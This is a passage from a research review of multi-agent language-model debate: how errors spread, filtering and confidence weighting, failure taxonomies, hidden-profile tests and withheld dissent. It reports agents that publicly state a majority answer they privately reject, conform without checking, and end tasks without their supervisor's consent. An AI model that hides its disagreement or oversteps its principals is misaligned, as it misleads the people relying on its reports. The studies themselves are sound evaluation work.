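Suppose three agents all choose A from four options. If each then has a one in ten chance of choosing again at random from all four, A loses its majority 2% of the time. If the chance is one in three, A loses it 16% of the time. If agents instead change their answers only to join a majority, every two-to-one split becomes unanimous.

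Hao and colleagues' experiments showed that models differ greatly in both respects. In Wang and Yang's debates on the second medical set, Llama lost its majority on 2% of questions and Qwen on 14.2%.

The number of rounds probably matters too. Because all the agents revise at the same time, two agents that persuade each other swap answers, as the two teams did over the cans of paint. A study that stops after one round, like Wang and Yang's, may count this as disagreement. Batra and colleagues ran up to twelve rounds, which gave the agents more time to settle on one answer.

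Some of the difference may come from how researchers treat unreadable replies. Shu's debates, for example, would have shown much less agreement if items with an unreadable verdict had counted as failures to agree. Unreadable replies, which a fixed format would help to prevent, may also explain some of Wang and Yang's lost majorities.

### One wrong message in every prompt

When every agent reads every message, one agent's mistake appears in every agent's next prompt. If a second agent adopts it, the next round contains two versions of the mistake, perhaps with different arguments for it. Even if the system passes on only the latest round, the mistake can last as long as some agent keeps restating it.

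Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, model this by assuming that an agent that has read *N* wrong messages answers correctly with probability

*e*^(−*αN*)

where a larger *α* means that the agent is more easily misled. With *α* at 0.5, the probability is 100% after no wrong messages, 61% after one, 37% after two and 22% after three. If three agents are each right 70% of the time at first, their average accuracy after one exchange is 69%. With *α* at 0.3, it would rise to 78%.

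The formula explains why an error can spread, but it makes filtering look too easy. In the formula, correct messages have no effect, so a filter loses nothing by deleting them. Deleting every message would even raise the predicted accuracy to 100%, although the agent would then be answering alone again.

Tian and colleagues tested two filters on debates between three agents. The first has the model label each message as right, wrong or uncertain, then removes those labeled wrong. This usually increased token use by 13% to 41%. The second keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model. This reduced token use by about 30%.

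The second filter worked best with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it raised the debate's accuracy on competition mathematics from 71.2% to 80.2%. Most of that gain only recovered accuracy that the debate had lost, since a single answer from the model scored 77.8%. A vote over six answers scored 82.0% with fewer tokens. With the general model Qwen2.5-7B, both filters lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 91.8% to 89.0%.

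### Keeping the messages that disagree

In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared masking with two other methods. The first adds an uncertainty score to each message, based on how low a probability the model assigned to the words of the answer. The second, which they developed, adds the same scores and the result of the last vote, then has another model choose the messages that differ most from each other and from the majority. They used four agents, up to two rounds and six tasks, from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

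| | Vote, no debate | Ordinary debate | Masking | Uncertainty scores | Keeping disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 54.6 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 69.4 | 71.1 |

Masking, which kept only the half of the messages that the model was most confident in, did worse than ordinary debate with three of the four models. Confidence was therefore often a poor guide to which messages were right. Uncertainty scores alone raised or lowered the average by about a point or less.

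Keeping disagreement beat the vote with every model, by one to six points, but the comparison favours the debate method. The vote used only four answers, and Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate method, which a designer couldn't reliably choose without knowing the correct answers.

Disagreement also explains only part of the gain. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% and the full method scored 79.7%. The method still scored 73.0% when its filter kept similar messages instead of conflicting ones, so most of the improvement on that task must come from other parts of the design, such as showing agents the last vote.

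The filter returns only the numbers of the messages to keep, and a program then copies those messages unchanged. When the filter had to return the text of the messages instead, the smallest model's arithmetic score fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, below its score in ordinary debate. Small models often broke the format or lost information when they copied the messages.

### Weighting messages by confidence

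A system can also pass on every message but give some more weight than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two such designs. ReConcile weights the agents' final votes by their stated confidence, which it first adjusts because some models habitually report higher numbers than others. DebUnc attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message during the debate, either in words or by changing how strongly the receiving model attends to the message.

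In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) rate each agent's messages by its past accuracy instead of its stated confidence. The system records past debates and which agents were right. In a new debate, it finds similar situations and averages the agent's past results, giving more weight to replies that resemble its current one. If three past replies have similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two were right, the score is 1.4/2.0 = 0.70. The system labels messages that score above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence. When most agents agree, it also looks for more varied past cases, including some in which a similar majority was wrong.

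Weights of this kind could in theory offset a large majority. In the earlier example based on Estornell and Liu's model, halving the weight of the six messages for A would reduce the odds from 8:1 to 1:1. But a label in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will weight the message this way. Jin and colleagues report consistent gains over other debate methods, but their system needs information about which past debates ended correctly, which in the experiments came from the benchmarks' answer keys.

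Pitre and colleagues found that stated confidence rose by 10.5 points between the first and last round when the outcome was wrong, but by only 5.5 points when it was right. Final confidence averaged 89 out of 100 for wrong outcomes and 93 for right ones, so a threshold that excluded most of the wrong answers would also exclude many right ones.

The same threshold may not suit every agent either. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested how well confidence identified serious reasoning failures in two debate roles. It scored 0.804 for the Constructor and 0.634 for the Auditor, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

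Training can make stated confidence more informative. Zhu and colleagues used a reward that penalizes agents according to their stated confidence. Before scaling, an agent that states 90% confidence loses 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, while one that states 50% loses 0.69 either way. High confidence therefore lowers the average penalty only if the agent is usually right. They also rewarded correct answers during the debate, because an untrained agent may ignore the scores in its prompt.

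### Longer debates and weaker judges

Extra rounds can also mislead a judge who reads a debate between agents that never change sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue for opposite answers to questions about a short story. The judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. With three rounds of debate, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without debate.

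When Khan and colleagues extended the debates to as many as six rounds, the results were best after one or two. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed about level. Khan and colleagues suggest that weaker judges couldn't weigh the arguments as they accumulated, and that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive over time. The length of the transcript may also have lowered accuracy, since unrelated text alone did so for some models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment.

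These judges are old models, so the point at which accuracy began to fall probably doesn't apply to current ones. Khan and colleagues also found that the extra computation was better used to have GPT-4 Turbo judge the same debate several times and take the majority verdict. This raised its accuracy by four points, and three verdicts were enough.

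## What went wrong in 3,211 failed debates

Pitre and colleagues looked for faults in failed debates and compared them with debates that ended well. The people who read Becker and colleagues' drifting debates had a much smaller set and no successful debates for comparison. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets, covering company finances, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require facts from several documents. The agents got 3,543 tasks wrong, 3,211 of them after more than one round of debate.

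Teams had three, five or seven agents, running on open models from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120B. In most set-ups, debates lasted up to five rounds, and agents saw each other's answers and confidence scores. A debate stopped when all the agents agreed, and if they never did, a moderator chose the answer. Debates that stopped after the independent first answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer ones. But agents tend to agree at once on easy questions, so this gap doesn't show that discussion made the answers worse.

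### Labelling the transcripts

A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each failed debate and wrote three to eight short tags for its faults, with evidence from the transcript. The researchers then used models and clustering software to merge similar tags and sort them into six categories. A debate can fall into more than one category.

| Category | Share of failed debates (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
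| Recovery | 94.9 | Agents keep a mistaken interpretation after a correction |
| Consensus | 83.4 | Agents agree without checking the answer |
| Coordination | 53.0 | The moderator picks the wrong answer |
| Tools and evidence | 44.5 | An agent ignores a search result |
| Reasoning | 43.3 | An agent misreads the question |
| Communication | 14.2 | An agent sends a blank reply |

The recovery category applies whenever an error, a disagreement or a chance for correction arises and the group doesn't end up with the better-supported answer. Nearly every failed debate fits that description, so the 94.9% figure adds little to the fact that these debates ended wrong. Narrow labels can have the opposite problem and make a failure look rarer than it is. Only one of the 3,211 debates is labeled "sycophancy", but 1,053 are labeled "social convergence without verification", which covers agents that agree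 because others do.

Three annotators checked each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors matched one of the specific labels. When they later chose from the list of labels, their choices overlapped by 0.73, where 1 means identical. The automatic labels scored 0.84 out of 1 against the labels the annotators settled on. This is good agreement for such a long list, but the annotators knew that every debate had failed, so the check doesn't show how well the labels work on successful debates.

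### Comparison with 500 successful debates

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 multi-round debates that ended with the right answer, all from the six non-programming datasets. The table compares them with the failed debates from the same datasets.

| Share of debates with the error (%) | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Tools and evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
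| Consensus | 51 | 93 |
| Recovery | 37 | 94 |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20 | 71 |
| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 8 | 60 |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, and 91.2% of the successful ones contained at least one error of some kind. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful debates differ from failed ones in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

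The comparison can't show that premature consensus causes failure, because the two groups were labelled differently. The prompt for failed debates asked the model to explain why the debate had failed, while the prompt for successful ones asked for any errors without revealing the outcome. Communication errors came out almost twice as common in the successful debates (34.6% against 18.4%), which the researchers attribute to the difference in prompts. The label "persistent wrong framing" is also linked to failure by its definition, since a group that keeps a flawed interpretation after a correction will rarely reach the right answer. The failed debates were probably about harder questions, too.

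A smaller comparison in the same paper avoids most of these problems. To train a warning model, the researchers paired a right and a wrong debate on each of 152 questions. Another model labelled all 304 debates without knowing which were right. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, split almost evenly between right and wrong debates. If early agreement were a major cause of failure, it should have been more common in the wrong ones. One would expect an even split if early agreement mostly locks in whatever answer the group already favours. The pairs are few and the definition was somewhat stricter, but this is better evidence than the gap between 20% and 71%.

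An earlier study from the same group measured sudden agreement without a labelling model. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had agents state their position on a scale from −2 to 2 and calculated the standard deviation of these positions (the spread) in each round. They then divided the largest fall in spread between consecutive rounds by the total fall over the debate. If the spread goes from 1.6 to 0.2 to 0, the ratio is 1.4/1.6, or 88%, which suggests a collapse. If it goes from 1.6 to 1.1 to 0.5 to 0, the ratio is 38%. Calculating the ratio doesn't require an answer key, but it measures how suddenly agents agree, not how carefully, so agents that immediately accept a correct calculation get the same score as agents that immediately give in.

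That study found that debates with better scores on several such measures reached the right answer more often, especially when the group overturned a wrong majority. Some of this link is built into the design, since one of the measures gives better scores for well-argued changes of answer, and a group can't overturn a wrong majority unless some members change their answers.

### The order of errors

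In the failed debates, individual mistakes such as misreading the question were most common in round 1. Errors peaked in round 2, when agents first read each other's answers, and consensus errors became more frequent. Failures to recover made up a growing share of errors in later rounds.

This order is partly built into the categories, since agents must read their peers' responses before copying them, and an error must occur before a group can fail to recover from it. Pitre and colleagues therefore tested whether one error made another more likely than usual, compared with debates of similar length at the same round. After premature consensus, agents later ignored a tool's result in 11.6% of debates, 2.8 times the usual rate. The link was weaker in the other direction. After agents ignored a tool's result, premature consensus followed in 70.7% of debates, 1.4 times the usual rate.

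Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing often occurred in the same debate, but neither made the other more likely to follow. Agents that have settled on an answer may stop looking at evidence, or the same error-prone models may make both errors.

### Documents, team size and roles

Changing one part of a system while keeping the questions the same gives stronger evidence about causes. Retrieval, which lets agents consult relevant documents, had by far the largest effect. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets of questions that combine facts from several documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

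| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, question only | 39 | 34 | 37 |
| HotpotQA, with retrieval | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| MuSiQue, question only | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| MuSiQue, with retrieval | 53 | 50 | 53 |

The gain probably has little to do with debate. Without the documents, the agents had to rely on memory, and a single agent with the same documents might have improved as much. The result still fits Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem that agents with no outside information can't add information by talking to each other.

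Going from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, even though the added agents included gpt-oss-120B, the largest model in the experiment. Over the ten set-ups that Pitre and colleagues ran at both sizes, accuracy averaged 56.3% with three agents and 55.8% with seven.

Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but overruled correct minorities more often. When some agents started with the right answer but were in the minority, the group ended up right about 41% of the time with three agents and 12% with seven. (These rates combine two figures that the researchers report separately.)

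Assigning roles such as sceptic or verifier had no detectable effect. On ethics questions, debates with and without roles both averaged 61.5% accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy was much higher with roles than in the question-only debates, but the roles also gave some agents access to documents. Having a supervisor direct the discussion made agents switch back and forth between answers less, but it did not reduce failures.

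### Majorities gained and lost

Pitre and colleagues recorded whether the majority was right in the first round and whether the final answer was right. Debate seems to do better in their results than in most of those in earlier sections. In 20.7% of all runs, the first majority was wrong and the final answer was right, while the reverse happened in only 3.6%. About 34% of the runs that started with a wrong majority ended with a right answer, and about 9% of those that started with a right majority ended with a wrong one.

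| Percent of runs | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at first | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.8 | 2.0 | 36.8 | 47.7 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9 | 4.8 | 41.3 | 61.3 |
| General knowledge | 13.2 | 1.4 | 54.3 | 66.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.2 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 63.0 |
| MuSiQue | 16.3 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 35.6 |
| Ethics | 3.3 | 12.3 | 70.5 | 61.5 |
| All | 20.7 | 3.6 | 38.7 | 55.8 |

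The last two columns imply that debate raised accuracy by 17 points, but other recent experiments found gains of between zero and about two points. The medical questions account for some of the larger gain. The first majority answer was right on only 7.2% of them, worse than guessing among four or five options, yet the same groups finished at 63%. The models probably knew more medicine in round 1 than their recorded accuracy suggests. Without the medical questions, accuracy still rises from about 44% to 55%.

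Missing answers probably explain much of the rest. In 46.3% of debates, at least one reply was blank or reached no answer, and half of the agents that failed to answer gave an answer in the next round. If the first majority counts as wrong because agents hadn't answered yet, a later correct majority counts as a recovery even though no mistake was corrected. This also fits the finding that a correct minority won the group over in only 5.8% of runs, while 20.7% recovered.

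*MASLab* (2025), a study that compared many multi-agent systems in one codebase, found that this problem can account for more than half of a system's errors. In the agent framework AgentVerse, running on Qwen2.5-14B, formatting problems that left no final answer made up 53% of the errors on a hard multiple-choice test and 57% on competition mathematics.

Discussion probably did produce some of the recoveries, since in role-based debates on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, agents with documents could pass on facts that the others lacked. But without a reflection control, it is unclear how many recoveries needed discussion.

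On the ethics questions, which had two possible answers and no documents for the agents to consult, debate lowered accuracy by nine points. It overturned about 17% of the correct majorities and corrected about 11% of the wrong ones. This is closer to the conformity experiments, where agents had only one another's opinions to go on.

In the table, about 92% of the wrong final answers came from groups whose first majority was already wrong or missing. Pitre and colleagues' main conclusion, that these were failures of recovery, is accurate, but most of the answers would also have been wrong if the agents had voted without debating. Better first answers would have prevented these errors, just as better discussion would.

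### Predicting an error one round ahead

After each round, the warning model estimates whether a particular error will begin in the next one. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its 40 inputs describe how the agents' answers are split, how they have changed and how confident the agents say they are. It doesn't read the messages. Pitre and colleagues tested it on the 304 paired debates, each time leaving out one pair and training on the rest.

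The warning system caught 69% of premature consensus cases, or about 92 of the 134 affected debates. Four in ten of its warnings, about 62, were false alarms (a precision of 0.60). It classified 66% of debates correctly, compared with 56% for a system that never gave a warning. Warning whenever the agents disagreed caught 97% of cases, but fewer than half of those warnings were correct.

Inconsistent labels limit how well any warning model can do. When a model labeled premature consensus twice, the two runs agreed on only 81% of debates. The warning model did best at predicting that a group would fail to recover after an agent gave no answer, with a precision of 0.88. But a rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer was about as good overall, with lower precision and fewer missed cases.

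A bigger problem for designers is that the model predicts the premature consensus label, not whether the answer is wrong. Premature consensus was about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that didn't, so even a correct warning is little evidence of a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that a warning could trigger a check of the evidence, but they didn't test whether that would improve accuracy. Becker and colleagues' drift detector did lead to a repair, although most of its alarms were false.

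### Two other ways of sorting failures

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods with nine models on 13 sets of text and image questions. They sorted 100 failed debates by hand into four categories. In 65%, the agents reinforced each other's mistakes. In 17%, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not chosen as the final answer. In the remaining 18%, either correct agents gave in to a wrong consensus or the debate deteriorated through repetition or changes of format.

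So the agents had a correct answer and lost it in at most about a third of these failures. Pitre and colleagues report a similar figure, with a correct minority overruled in about 30% of the runs that ended wrong. "Reinforced each other's mistakes" is harder to interpret, because if all the agents started with the same mistake, they would have been wrong without any debate.

Li and colleagues also found that extra rounds helped little, but they conclude that extra agents usually help. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six. But a plain vote over five answers got 56.8%, almost the same as the 57.0% from five debating agents, so the gain probably came from having more answers to count.

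The best-known classification of failures covers systems in which agents divide up a job, such as writing a program, rather than debate. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read about 150 transcripts closely and drew up a list of 14 failures, called MAST. They then used a language model to apply the list to 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks. The most common failure was repeating steps (15.7%), followed by taking actions that didn't match the agent's stated reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%).

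The 14 percentages add up to 100, so the 15.7% must be repeated steps' share of all the labels, not the share of runs with a repeated step. For example, if one run has a repeated step and another has both a repeated step and a failed check, both runs have a repetition, but repetitions make up only two of the three labels.

The share of runs with repeated steps can be much higher. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to a single agent that diagnosed faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so repetition wastes computation but is a poor sign of failure. Incorrect checking separated the groups better, occurring in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. This contrast has the same weakness as the one for persistent wrong framing, because an agent that approves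 a wrong diagnosis when checking it has both checked incorrectly and failed.

The three classifications differ on the main failures partly because they use different labels. MAST has no category for premature consensus, and a debate about a multiple-choice question has few steps to repeat. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up to MAST, argues that designers should derive the categories from each system's transcripts. Even then, people may disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), expert annotators disagreed about which step was to blame in up to about 60% of cases.

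Changing the system and running it again is a better test of a suspected cause. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a simulated software company in which some agents ended discussions without the chief executive's consent. Clarifying the roles so that the chief executive had the final say raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and adding a check against the goals of the whole task raised it by 15.6. The test used only 30 programming tasks, so these gains amount to about three and five more finished programs.

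## Teams in which each agent holds part of the information

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same evidence, and a vote often did as well as a discussion. A vote can't replace discussion when each agent holds only some of the facts needed for the answer.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, A and B. All three know three advantages of A and one of B. Each also knows one further advantage of B that the others don't. If every advantage counts equally, each agent sees three points for A and two for B, so it picks A. Together they know three points for A and four for B. They all vote for the worse supplier, and a hundred more samples from each agent wouldn't change the result. Some of the rules described earlier for saving computation would also fail here. A system that skips the debate when the first answers agree would never start one, and a filter that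 passes on only differing answers would pass on nothing.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Consilience* (2026) traces the idea to a 1985 study by Stasser and Titus, and cites a 2012 meta-analysis of experiments with people. In those experiments, groups talked much more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew, and they found the right option less often than groups whose members all knew every fact.

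### Anthropic's experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a hidden-profile test of the company's Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

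*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the experiments, reports scores of 17% to 18% for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and about 36% for Sonnet 5. Four agents tossing coins would have given the better option a majority 31% of the time, so three of the models did worse than chance. Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better, but most of the evidence for this is one model's large lead.

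A companion experiment tested the opposite problem, trusting a source too much. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the listener could catch the liar by comparing them, but nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

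Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical would protect them from the liar but also lead them to dismiss a lone colleague with decisive evidence. It expects making them more open to do the reverse, but it tested neither change. The argument is plausible for a model that trusts every source equally, but Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model that judges sources well can apparently improve on both problems.

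### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, varied how agreeable or hostile the agents were. Their benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one, four agents must evacuate people to a western city, an eastern town or a northern hill. All four know that the city and the town have shelter and supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the city's bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the town's tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining the facts about the river and the dam, and the tunnel only by combining the facts about the truck and the fire. The right choice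 is the hill, which still has a driveway.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, still below the 60.4% scored by people who had all the facts.

On the same three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% with the ordinary prompt, 20% to 24% when told to be cooperative, and 1.7% when told to be confrontational. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised the score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Making one of the four agents adversarial raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. These figures are rough because they come from only three tasks, but they suggest that no single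 level of dissent suits every model.

Li and colleagues then tested whether agents fail to share their facts or fail to combine them. The table gives percentage accuracy on 18 tasks.

| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange, then a decision | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent first discloses all its facts | 92.6 | 98.2 |

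Both models could nearly always combine the facts once they had been shared, so the main problem was getting the agents to share them. In the structured exchange, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and vote.

The gains in the table are probably too large. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but far lower on these 18 tasks, even though 15 of them were chosen at random. The structured exchange still scored almost 18 points above 55.0%.

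### Withheld answers and withheld facts

An agent can also withhold its disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents said in a discussion with what they answered when told that nobody would see the reply. A difference between the two shows that the setting changed the answer, though the private reply may not be what the model "really believes".

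Their mathematical model has three rates. When an agent privately disagrees with the majority it sees, it states the majority's answer anyway with probability *c*. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. The third rate, *γ*, is how often agents that state their own view and see dissent switch from wrong to right, minus how often they switch from right to wrong. A small correct minority grows only if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

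*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the threshold is 0.6, so a team can recover from a wrong majority if it withholds half of its dissent but not if it withholds 70%.

In tests with nine models, the further a team's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less discussion improved on the first vote. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. The researchers also set the rate directly for four models. Forcing agents always to state the majority's answer nearly removed the gain from discussion, but forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so telling them to answer honestly could change little.

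Even when those answers are sincere, the team can still lack the facts it needs. Models that reason before replying mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, made less use of the evidence it received but shared the decisive facts more often, and it gained more from discussion. Mansuri and colleagues also found that teams recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicts. The formula tracks only answers, and the extra recoveries happened when agents shared their private facts.

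### Competing, agreeing and filling gaps

Agents that see the same text can still notice different things in it. In their reply to debate's critics, Chen and colleagues argue that debate often fails to use these differences because of what it rewards. They compared competitive debate, in which agents defend opposing answers and try to convince a judge, with consensus-seeking debate, in which agents revise their answers until they agree. They used RealMistake, a benchmark in which models look for mistakes in another model's responses.

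Two agents have complementary errors if one tends to be right where the other is wrong. Suppose they each check the same 100 responses. One misjudges 20 and the other misjudges 25, including 8 that the first also misjudges. A judge that always sided with whichever agent was right would misjudge only those 8, which is 60% fewer than the better agent. Chen and colleagues found that such a judge would make 18% to 77% fewer errors across all pairs of models and tasks. Lucky guesses inflate this figure, as they do the oracle gap. With only two possible verdicts, a partner that guessed at random would appear to reduce errors by 50%.

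A competitive debater benefits from winning whether or not it is right. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case its messages carry no information about the answer, so the judge does best to ignore them. But in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where only the debaters could read the story, competitive debate made the judges much more accurate. Agents that seek consensus fail differently, because they drop their disagreements, which are the best clue to where one of them has made a mistake. In the experiments, the answers these agents settled on in disputed cases depended little on which answer was right.

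In ColMAD, the proposed alternative, the agents are instructed to help the judge by adding evidence the other has missed and conceding points the other has right. They must quote the text, and a program checks the quotations. They also state their confidence and name ways their own claims could be wrong. The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 combines the share of mistakes found, which gets more weight, with the share of alarms that were correct. The first model in each pair also acts as the judge.

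| | Better agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD scores much higher than competitive debate but at most two or three points higher than the better agent alone, and GPT-4o mini did better alone than with the much weaker Mistral Small. The F2 score also favors agents that flag many responses. If half of the responses contained mistakes, an agent that flagged every response would score 83. In a separate single run with the first pair, ColMAD gained 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on F1, which weights precision and recall equally.

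ColMAD's theory assumes that the agents try to inform the judge, which prompts can encourage but not guarantee. Still, a vote between the two models levelled off at about 82 on F2 even with 28 calls, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain ColMAD's gain.

### What votes and debates discard

*Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one signal can be produced from another by dropping details or adding noise, an ideal decision-maker never does better with the reduced signal, whatever the decision. Votes and debate transcripts are both reduced versions of the agents' private information, so neither can be more useful to such a decision-maker than all of that information together.

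In the supplier example, the vote reduces seven facts to "A, A, A". It discards the facts, how sure each agent was, and whether the agents were relying on the same evidence. A debate also loses whatever the agents don't mention. The theorem sets an upper bound but doesn't rank debate against voting, since a debate in which every agent disclosed everything would reach that bound. The theorem also assumes that the reader makes perfect use of what it receives.

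Reporting probabilities instead of votes preserves more of the agents' information. Suppose each advantage doubles the odds that a supplier is the better one. The shared facts favour A by 4 to 1, and each agent's private fact reduces this to 2 to 1. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 8 to 1 for A, but this counts the shared facts three times. Dividing by the two extra copies, 4 × 4, gives the correct odds of 2 to 1 for B. No agent has to reveal its private fact, but whoever combines the odds has to know what the shared facts alone imply.

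Zhang and colleagues' method multiplies the agents' probabilities without this correction, so it would choose A. It suits agents whose knowledge comes from separate sources. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, a team of five different models using this method beat the best competing vote or debate by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

Sharing probabilities sometimes doesn't help agents, even when the probabilities are correct. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. If the agents instead tell each other which type was ordered and which arrived, they know immediately whether the two match.

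In a longer version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave all 60. Always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as combining the probabilities, since 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible.

### When exchange has something to add

Discussion can add information only if some agents have information that others lack. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), agents that predicted future events benefited from discussion when a program gave them different evidence, but benefited little when they all read the same material. Agents can also gather different information by dividing up a search. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of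 the code alone. Within the same directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw found, but only 12 flaws were found by both.

If all the facts fit into one prompt, a designer should first try giving them to one agent, because single agents with complete information did best in both Anthropic's test and HiddenBench. Discussion makes more sense when there are too many facts to send or the agents can't share them freely. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and another had the manual. When messages were limited to 64 tokens in total, the agents got 74 of 100 answers right by sending manual entries blindly and all 100 by asking for the relevant entry first. A compressed copy of a small manual worked as well as asking. With 1,024 entries, the compressed manual fitted into 256 tokens, but the model that read it got 22 of 25 questions right, while the agents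 that asked first got all 25. Giving that model more room to reason closed the gap.

Discussion is also more useful when the agents with good information are outnumbered. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a vote among agents given the same mixture of good and false information. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent persuaded some of the peers who would have outvoted it. When most agents were misinformed, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points with two of the three models. A designer seldom knows in advance whether most of a team is misinformed, and can't tell from the first vote.

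## Users who must repair a conversation turn by turn

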